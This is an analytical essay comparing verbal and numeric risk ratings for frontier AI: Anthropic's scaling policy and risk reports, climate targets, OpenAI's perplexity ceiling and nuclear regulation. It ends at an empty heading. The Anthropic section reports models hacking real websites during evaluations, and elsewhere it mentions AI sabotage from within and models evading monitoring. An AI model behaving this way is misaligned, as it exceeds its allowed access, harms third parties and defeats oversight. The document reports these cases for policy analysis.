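Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for studying how verbal risk ratings work in frontier AI, because the company has rated its own risks in words several times and outsiders have reviewed the results. The first version, in 2023, consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards.

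Version 3 replaced much of this system in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.
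- Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them and other companies to respond, but its own uncertainty made for a weak case.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the higher levels called for. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

The ambiguous thresholds were mostly written in words, so the first reason isn't an argument for words over numbers. Numbers might not have helped much either. If biologists can't tell whether a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 or by 20 percentage points, Anthropic would be just as unsure whether the model had crossed a limit of 10.

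Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), relies even more on judgement. It recommends, as a standard for the whole industry, that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't leave attackers "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic prefers this to a fixed list of controls for future models, which it found "overly rigid". It also admits that companies may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

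"Significantly more likely" could refer to a relative or an absolute increase. Suppose a model raises a small group's chance of carrying out a devastating attack from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100,000. The tenfold relative increase sounds significant, but the absolute increase is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If 1,000 such groups try, the model adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. Two reviewers could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the developer had met the standard. Critics make the same complaint about "meaningful" help in other developers' frameworks.

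### From "very low" to "low"

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which rates the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first. It gave these ratings:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging an organisation from within | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI automating research and development | "Very low" |
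| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The report does contain a few numbers. For example, Anthropic describes the sabotage it worries about as causing a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a rise of 50% or more. The rise is proportional, so a 50% increase would turn a 10% chance of catastrophe into 15%, and a 0.1% chance into 0.15%. Anthropic doesn't give the starting figure or the probability that such sabotage will happen.

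The rating for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, has a longer history. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. When Anthropic assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it again chose "very low", but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August, it changed the rating to "low".

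The August rating covered newer models, including an internal one called Model 2, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the rating because of a set of incidents. In the explanation quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It raised the rating to allow for the chance that it was wrong.

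Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one of the failures behind this caution. Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

In April, the risk rose but the main word in the rating stayed the same. In August, Anthropic raised the rating although it thought the old one was probably still right. That was the cautious choice, and its explanation was unusually frank, but an outsider who saw only the ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion both times.

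Anthropic's policy gives no numeric range for either word. Mowshowitz, who went through the 186-page August report, knows of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", so he considers the conclusion "kind of vibey". He thinks "very low" would be misleading at best and is inclined to say "medium". He and Anthropic might disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, or they might agree about it and use different words. The Next Web discusses why "the misalignment number" moved, although Anthropic had published no number.

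### Multiplying words

The reasoning behind the August rating has the form of a calculation. As Mowshowitz sets it out, Anthropic divides misalignment into types, and the risk from each type is:

Risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) puts these quantities into words. It says that severe misalignment that widely affects a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

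Combining "very unlikely" with "somewhat likely" requires choosing a number for each. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" allows a chance of up to 10%. If "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, the expected harm is up to 4% of what this kind of misalignment would do if nothing stopped it. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.004% of that amount. Few people would call 4% low when the harm could include a global catastrophe.

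Verbal ratings show the steps of the argument publicly, so critics can dispute them one at a time. Mowshowitz, for example, disputes that Anthropic would be even "somewhat likely" to contain a problem it had failed to detect. But he can't show how much his objection changes the overall risk.

### What outside reviewers could dispute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed both reports' sections on automated research. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research until progress is too fast for anyone to control. In May 2026, METR published original and updated reviews of the February section, which had rated the risk "very low". The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), still concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR was criticising the report's argument, and the risk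 might still have been very low.

METR had much more access for its review of the August section, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. That threshold, one of the few in the policy with a number, is met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

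METR could make a definite claim about the threshold because "twice the earlier rate" means the same thing to METR as to Anthropic. METR's agreement that the risk was "low" is harder to interpret, since the two may have had different probabilities in mind.

Even so, the number didn't settle the matter, because a figure can depend on definitions that are as open to argument as any adjective. Anthropic had reworded the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that such a trend might continue instead of speeding up, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

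The reviewers' independence also matters more when the rating is a word, because readers can't check the rating themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

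### Are words more honest about ignorance?

The best argument for words is that nobody knows the probabilities. In the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic says the probabilities for automated research are "difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. If its experts can't agree on a figure, publishing one would misrepresent what they believe. Readers who see a phrase like "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" at least know not to rely on it too heavily.

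A wide numeric range, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 per year", conveys far more uncertainty than "low" does, and readers can see how much.

Using vague words can also lose information that people have. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts about world politics and rounded them to categories like those that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the exact figures had contained useful information. However, those questions had answers within months or years, and nobody has shown that people can make such fine distinctions about AI catastrophes.

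Using words instead of numbers does little to resolve the other objections. An outsider can't check "very low" any more easily than "below 1 in 10,000", a company can interpret a word to suit itself as easily as it can adjust an estimate, and calling a grave risk "low" may also make it sound acceptable. The one clear advantage of words is that they give a plaintiff's lawyer less to use against the company.

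A verbal rating can also work as a tolerance. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is "high", and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its policy requires it to publish a report analyzing its competitors and the benefits of continuing. If that reason plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. These requirements depend on where "high" begins, which the policy doesn't define.

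Anthropic could define each term as a probability range, as the IPCC does, and print the range beside the word. For example, "very low" could mean less than 1 in 10,000 per year, "low" 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and "medium" 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Readers would then know roughly what changed in August, and whether Mowshowitz disagreed about the risk or only about the word. But if the company also promised to stop whenever a risk reached "medium", it would have a numeric tolerance of 1 in 1,000 per year and would have to defend that number.

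## What do climate temperature targets show about numeric ceilings?

Climate policy has the best-known numeric limit on a global danger. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every government agreed to hold global warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C. Both numbers limit a quantity scientists can measure, not the probability of a disaster. The world is about to pass 1.5 °C, so the climate record also offers evidence on whether a limit is still useful after it has been exceeded.

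### Where 2 °C came from

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2 °C limit on warming to a remark the economist William Nordhaus made almost in passing in the 1970s. He argued that 2 or 3 °C of warming would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years, but he gave no data. He called his own way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory", and decades later he had forgotten proposing the limit.

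In 1990, a group of international scientific advisers gave a different reason for the same number, warning that the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly above 2 °C. In 1995, the German government's advisers put the highest global average temperature of the past 800,000 years or so at 16.1 °C and added a margin of half a degree, which gave a ceiling of 16.6 °C. That was 1.3 °C above the average at the time, 15.3 °C, and adding the 0.7 °C of warming that had already happened gave a limit of 2 °C. The advisers chose the half-degree margin, and a full degree would have given a limit of 2.5 °C.

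European Union governments adopted a 2 °C limit on warming in 1996. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below that limit, although Jaeger and Jaeger found no discussion of the target in any IPCC report. In Paris, small island states threatened by rising seas successfully pushed to have 1.5 °C mentioned.

Scientists supplied evidence and rough rules, but politicians chose the 2 °C limit. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the limit to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s. Reto Knutti and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no scientific assessment had defended 2 °C as a safe level, and that calling any level safe requires a value judgement.

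Cost-benefit analysis didn't settle the number either. Nordhaus later calculated that the best policy would let warming reach about 3.5 °C. In 2005, EU governments claimed that the benefits of a 2 °C limit outweighed the costs, but Jaeger and Jaeger show that the governments' figures, taken at face value, would have justified a limit of 1 °C or even 0.5 °C.

Jaeger and Jaeger still defend the 2 °C target as a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out. Many European cities have a speed limit of 50 km/h rather than 47 or 53, and nobody has to prove that 50 is the best number. The same argument could support a numeric tolerance for AI. Developers are more likely to agree on 1 in 10,000 than on 1 in 8,000, even though there may be no better argument for it.

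### From a temperature to a carbon budget

A temperature limit doesn't tell a government how much coal its power stations may burn. It became more useful around 2009, when researchers showed that warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Any limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit:

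Budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 billion tonnes

Long-term warming had reached about 1.4 °C by 2025. If methane and other gases add another 0.1 °C, a 2 °C limit leaves 0.5 °C for CO2, which means people can emit about 1,100 billion more tonnes of it. At the current rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, they would reach that total in about 26 years. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, did a fuller calculation in late 2025 and got 1,055 billion tonnes.

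These budgets give only an even chance of success, because the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.45. The IPCC therefore publishes smaller budgets for people who want better odds. The table subtracts the roughly 250 billion tonnes that people emitted from 2020 to 2025:

| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Budget from 2020 (billion tonnes) | Left at the start of 2026 | Years left at current emissions |
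|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 | 1,100 | 26 |
| 67% | 1,150 | 900 | 21 |
| 83% | 900 | 650 | 15 |

Someone has to choose which probability to plan around. A government that plans for a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C accepts a one-in-three chance of passing it, even if the whole world stays within the carbon budget. So climate policy needs a numeric risk tolerance as well as a temperature, and the usual choice is extremely lax by the standards of nuclear power.

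### Pledges and court cases

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge to cut emissions and renews it every five years. Nobody can fine a country that breaks its pledge. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up the pledges each year and reports how far they fall short of what the agreement's temperature limits require.

Courts have used the numbers more forcefully. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court considered a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes, which government advisers had based on a limit of 1.75 °C and a 67% chance of meeting it. Germany's climate law would have let the country use most of this budget by 2030. The court ruled that the law left too much of the burden for later, and parliament moved its deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country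 had not quantified a limit on its emissions.

In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5 °C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal and said that countries must make pledges that can contribute adequately to meeting it. A country that breaches its climate obligations may have to pay reparations. The opinion isn't binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases that end in binding rulings.

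A global limit doesn't determine any one company's share. In 2021, a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to cut emissions but found no accepted percentage that applies to a single company. A tolerance for the whole AI industry would lead to the same dispute over each developer's share unless a regulator assigned the shares.

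### Missing the limit

The World Meteorological Organization estimates that 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average, making it the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. Its figure for 2025 is about 1.44 °C. The limit refers to an average over decades, so a single hot year doesn't break it. But EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026) reports that scientists expect the long-term average to pass 1.5 °C near the end of this decade.

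UNEP called a temporary breach "inevitable" in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a climate blog post, reproduces UNEP's main figures. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, and current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. If countries carried out their pledges in full, warming would reach 2.6 °C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

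UNEP now measures the gap against an "overshoot" scenario, in which warming passes 1.5 °C and later comes back down. This scenario has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. It requires emissions to fall 45% from their 2025 level by 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Lowering the temperature by 0.25 °C through CO2 removal alone would mean removing about 560 billion tonnes more than people emit, or 13 years of today's emissions.

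The new scenario also makes the gap look smaller. Under the pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 25 billion tonnes above last year's 1.5 °C scenario but 16 billion tonnes above the new one. UNEP had a good reason for the change, since the old scenario assumed cuts that should have begun in 2020, and it published both figures. A developer that had exceeded its own risk tolerance might be less open about changing it.

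The political scientist Oliver Geden warned of this problem in 2015. Advisers had been saying for years that time was about to run out to meet the 2 °C target. As emissions kept rising, modellers kept the target achievable in their models by assuming that later generations would remove more CO2, so politicians never had to admit that their policies were failing. On this view, a distant ceiling can excuse delay, because people can nearly always imagine a way to get back under it.

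David Victor and Charles Kennel wanted governments to abandon the 2 °C goal. In a 2014 article in *Nature*, they called it effectively unachievable and said it let politicians pretend to be acting. They preferred a set of planetary "vital signs", such as the heat stored in the oceans. In a reply to critics, *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), they argued that goals should come with indicators based on what governments and companies can deliver. A government can control how many coal plants it licenses but not the global temperature.

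Jaeger and Jaeger expected the world to pass 2 °C, but they thought this was no argument against the target, just as speeding is no argument against speed limits. However, police can fine drivers who speed, and the Paris Agreement has no equivalent penalty.

### Did the missed number still change policy?

Around the time of the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected existing policies to lead to 3–3.5 °C of warming by 2100. It now expects 2.8 °C. Most of that improvement came several years ago, and EconoTimes reports that progress has stalled since 2021. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

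Some of this would have happened without a temperature limit. Germany began subsidising solar power heavily in 2000, and Chinese factories later made the panels cheap. The limit's influence is easier to see in laws and promises. After the IPCC reported in 2018 that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require net zero CO2 emissions by about 2050, dozens of governments adopted that date or one close to it. The German court could require parliament to do more because advisers had converted the temperature limit into tonnes of CO2. The limits have probably reduced emissions too, but nobody can say by how much because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

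### Why a limit on AI risk is harder

Several independent groups measure the Earth's temperature, and their results agree closely. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe in this way.

Warming also does its damage gradually. Each extra tenth of a degree makes things worse, so there is still good reason to aim for 1.6 °C after missing 1.5 °C. An AI catastrophe might come suddenly, without a smaller one beforehand to make governments act. The world might also cool again after warming too much, but human extinction would be permanent.

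The climate limits are more like a ceiling on something developers can measure, such as the compute thresholds in existing laws. But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that the same amount of compute produces very different gains depending on the kind of training. A model given extra reasoning training can therefore be far more capable than you would expect from its total compute. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different quantity.

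### OpenAI's proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Suppose the model gives a probability *q* to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens:

Log-perplexity = −(log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₙ) / *N*

A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

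*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by log-perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores as a first step. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and he expects current methods of checking models to work less well by then. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to tools that read a model's written reasoning.

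OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Paris Agreement also has no penalties, but it does set numeric temperature targets.

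### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own scores in return. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he finds three drawbacks to using pretraining loss as a limit.

The score ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's older models, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3:

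| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A ceiling on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's scores hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A ceiling at about that level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. It would restrict much more today, because pretraining has improved greatly since GPT-5.2.

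Kaplan's next objection is that the score is easy to game. With almost no effort, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter "Z". It would assign zero probability to any token containing a "Z", so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be highly capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. This is Goodhart's law again, and temperature is much less exposed to it because an oil company can't easily change global temperature readings.

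Scores can mislead even when developers report them honestly. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 70 for each. If one developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 140, the first model scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.50, which seems far closer to the ceiling. Davidmanheim warns that this would happen to Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. An auditor could fix this fairly simply by testing every model on the same text and dividing each total by the number of words.

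*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the score doesn't necessarily track accuracy either. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that gives the right answer a 51% chance every time always picks correctly, and its perplexity is 1.96. Another model gives the right answer a 99% chance on nine questions out of ten and a 40% chance on the tenth, which it gets wrong, yet its perplexity is only 1.11.

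Kaplan's last objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous, because developers that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of the thousands of practice environments it uses for this training contributed to recent incidents.

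Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still support a ceiling. They add that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly if it were lifted or if someone stole the methods. But they think even a flawed limit would give people more time, and developers could amend it later. This resembles the defence of 2 °C as a focal point. The objection that the ceiling covers only pretraining is a reason to add other limits, and they would add one on the training methods themselves.

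Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures for the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Like Victor and Kennel's vital signs, a set of measures is harder to game than a single score, but it is also harder to turn into one limit that rival companies can agree on and the public can remember.

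None of these measures yet has a conversion factor like the 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes used to turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Until someone can make such predictions, a developer could prove that it had stayed below a ceiling on one of these measures, but neither the developer nor a regulator could calculate which ceiling would keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000.

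## Can a number inform a decision without deciding it?

A developer could estimate the risk itself instead of capping a measurable quantity, and compare the estimate with a numeric tolerance without letting that comparison alone determine the decision. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 per year. In a risk-based decision, the developer would reject a system with an estimated risk of 1 in 9,000 and approve one at 1 in 11,000. In a risk-informed decision, the estimate is one input alongside engineering rules, safety margins and judgement, so the developer could approve or reject either system.

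### Why the US nuclear regulator chose "risk-informed"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. A white paper in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1999) defines both terms. It splits risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

The NRC's older rules deal with only the first and third questions. Engineers chose a set of serious accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and required every plant to withstand them. They considered likelihood only informally, when deciding which accidents to include. Probabilistic risk assessment answers all three, because analysts estimate how often a wide range of accidents would happen and how much damage each would do.

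The NRC still declined to base decisions on these assessments alone. It thought a risk-based approach would rely on them more than their uncertainties allowed. One example it gave was completeness, because an assessment can't include an accident that nobody has thought of. The NRC made an exception for calculations that show a plant meets certain criteria, such as limits on radiation doses. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), the agency's chairman, Shirley Jackson, wanted to delete this exception, but the NRC kept it.

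Another commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, proposed a franker comparison, which the final paper left out. He credited the older approach with caution, because regulators habitually asked "what if we are wrong", but thought it couldn't show which equipment mattered most. Risk assessment, in his view, could rank the equipment but would always miss some threats. When the gaps were too large, regulators could fall back on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one.

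The engineer Apostolakis also argues in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that the two approaches complement each other. Engineers always combine the findings of a risk assessment with traditional safety requirements, so he thinks critics should judge the assessment as part of that combination. He also considers peer review essential. Risk assessment has struggled with software failures, human error during accidents and organisational safety culture. All three are central to the risks from frontier AI, so AI developers have even more reason than nuclear operators not to rely on the number alone.

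### How the number enters a decision

The NRC's best-known risk-informed procedure is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which it first issued in 1998. The current version, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies when a plant's operator wants to change the terms of its licence, for example to test some valves less often. It has four steps:

1. The operator defines the change, lists the rules and equipment it affects, and considers why the original requirement existed.
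2. Engineers check that the plant would keep enough layers of protection and wide enough safety margins, and calculate how much risk the change would add.
3. The operator plans how to monitor the equipment afterwards, so that it notices if the valves fail more often than the analysis assumed.
4. The operator submits the case, and NRC staff judge all of it together.

The number enters at the second step. Analysts calculate the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. For core damage, the guidelines are:

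| Added chance of core damage per year | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | The change meets the guideline |
| Less than 1 in a million | It considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | It doesn't normally consider the change |

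The guidelines for a large early release are ten times stricter.

Suppose that testing the valves less often adds 3 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, at a plant where the total is 4 in 100,000. The change meets the guideline, but the NRC can still refuse it if it leaves the plant too dependent on one safety system. If the change instead added 1.1 in 100,000, which is just over the guideline, the operator could argue that its analysis was too pessimistic or left out some benefits. The NRC describes the lines between the categories as "intentionally blurry".

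The NRC still reviews an application more closely as its figures approach a line in the guidelines. An operator near or slightly over a line has to explain what the change would achieve, whether a less risky version is practical and how much risk its earlier changes have added. Without the last requirement, an operator could split a large change into small ones. Twelve changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all count as very small, but together they would add more than 1 in 100,000.

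The NRC also specifies that the figure to compare with the guideline is the mean of the range of estimates. If an AI regulator did the same, a developer with a wide range of estimates couldn't pick the most convenient one.

The guidelines are strict limits in one situation. Some operators can approve certain changes themselves, but if the risk exceeds the guidelines, they have to take the case to the NRC, which can apply the same numbers flexibly.

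### The dispute over Part 53

The NRC derived its guidelines from health objectives it adopted as policy in 1986. Under these objectives, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' other risks of dying in an accident or of cancer. Americans then had a yearly chance of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and about 2 in 1,000 of dying of cancer. The objectives are therefore 5 in 10 million per year for prompt deaths from a reactor accident and 2 in a million per year for deaths from cancer.

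When NRC staff drafted Part 53, a new licensing rule meant to suit any type of reactor, they made these objectives a requirement. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, was among those who objected. Opponents argued that the objectives were goals for NRC policy and had never been a legal test for a single plant. They also worried that a binding number would lead to legal disputes over very uncertain calculations.

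In March 2024, the commissioners told the staff to remove the objectives. The version the NRC proposed that October instead has each applicant suggest a "comprehensive risk metric" and a target for it, which the NRC would review. White's *Risk Metrics*, written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, traces how this idea developed.

The two sides disagreed about whether the law should fix the number, though applicants would have to calculate risk either way. Letting applicants propose their own number is less worrying when an experienced regulator can reject it. An AI developer that chose its own measure and target would usually face no such check.

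### Fixed requirements beside probabilities

Regulators can also use probabilities for some risks and fixed requirements for others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine the two.

Airlines rate hazards by likelihood and severity, but an aircraft must also be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Banks estimate their probable losses, and regulators also test whether the banks would survive a specified recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme relies most on fixed requirements. It certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as a test of the hull's strength, and doesn't accept probabilities because nobody can verify them. Engineers do, however,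 use probabilities for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

The pattern is less clear in cybersecurity, where the main example of the fixed approach is a score for the severity of a software flaw. The score is neither a prohibition nor a guarantee that a system is safe.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that for some AI harms the probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove it. They admit that nobody can do this yet, because developers train models instead of designing them from known principles. The more modest aviation rule ensures that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a crash to zero. AI regulators could copy this kind of rule now, for example by requiring a release to stay reasonably safe if any one safeguard fails. Such a rule is also easier to apply than many of the proposed red lines, because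 testers can switch a safeguard off and see what happens.

### The proposal for AI

Koessler and colleagues would use numeric tolerances mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a tolerance, then map how a model's abilities could lead to serious harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance. Before releasing a new model, it would test for that level of ability, which is easier than estimating the risk. It could also compare the model's estimated risk with the tolerance, in case the capability threshold was wrong or out of date.

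The company wouldn't make either decision on the number alone. If a capability threshold allowed more risk than the tolerance, it might still keep the threshold because the capability was very useful or because the company had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. It would also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as backup safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would give the number more weight as risk estimates improve.

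This approach is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power because the other inputs to the decision are weaker. When the NRC doubts a risk estimate, it can rely on decades of engineering rules. If an AI developer doubts its estimate and its tests are also unreliable, much of the decision depends on the company's own judgement. Koessler and colleagues expect business considerations to influence the decision as well, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

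### What experts thought in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what experts want. Of the 379 people invited in the autumn of 2024, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
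| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Companies should disclose when they exceed a threshold | 0.81 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numeric ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

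Support for numbers was lukewarm, and 32.2% of participants were neutral about them, the largest neutral share for any statement. The average for a strict rule was zero, more likely because opposing answers cancelled out than because few people cared. That statement isn't among the five with the most neutral answers or the five with the most "I don't know" answers, and the figures for those lists imply that at least two-thirds of respondents took a side. A chart in the paper suggests that the statement was worded against a strict rule, but an average of zero means the same either way.

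Participants who worked for companies were less keen on the main part of Koessler and colleagues' proposal, that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds. They averaged −0.08 on this question, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Only about a fifth of participants worked for companies, so this comparison depends on few people.

The participants came from a network of AI experts at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and from researchers whom the organisers invited, so the sample wasn't random. Every question was optional, and fewer than 120 people answered the one about a strict rule. Participants may also have understood terms such as "risk threshold" differently. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and acknowledge that the survey may have implied they are. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal by Koessler and colleagues.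 The answers are two years old, and participants may have changed their minds after seeing much more capable models.

### One release under both approaches

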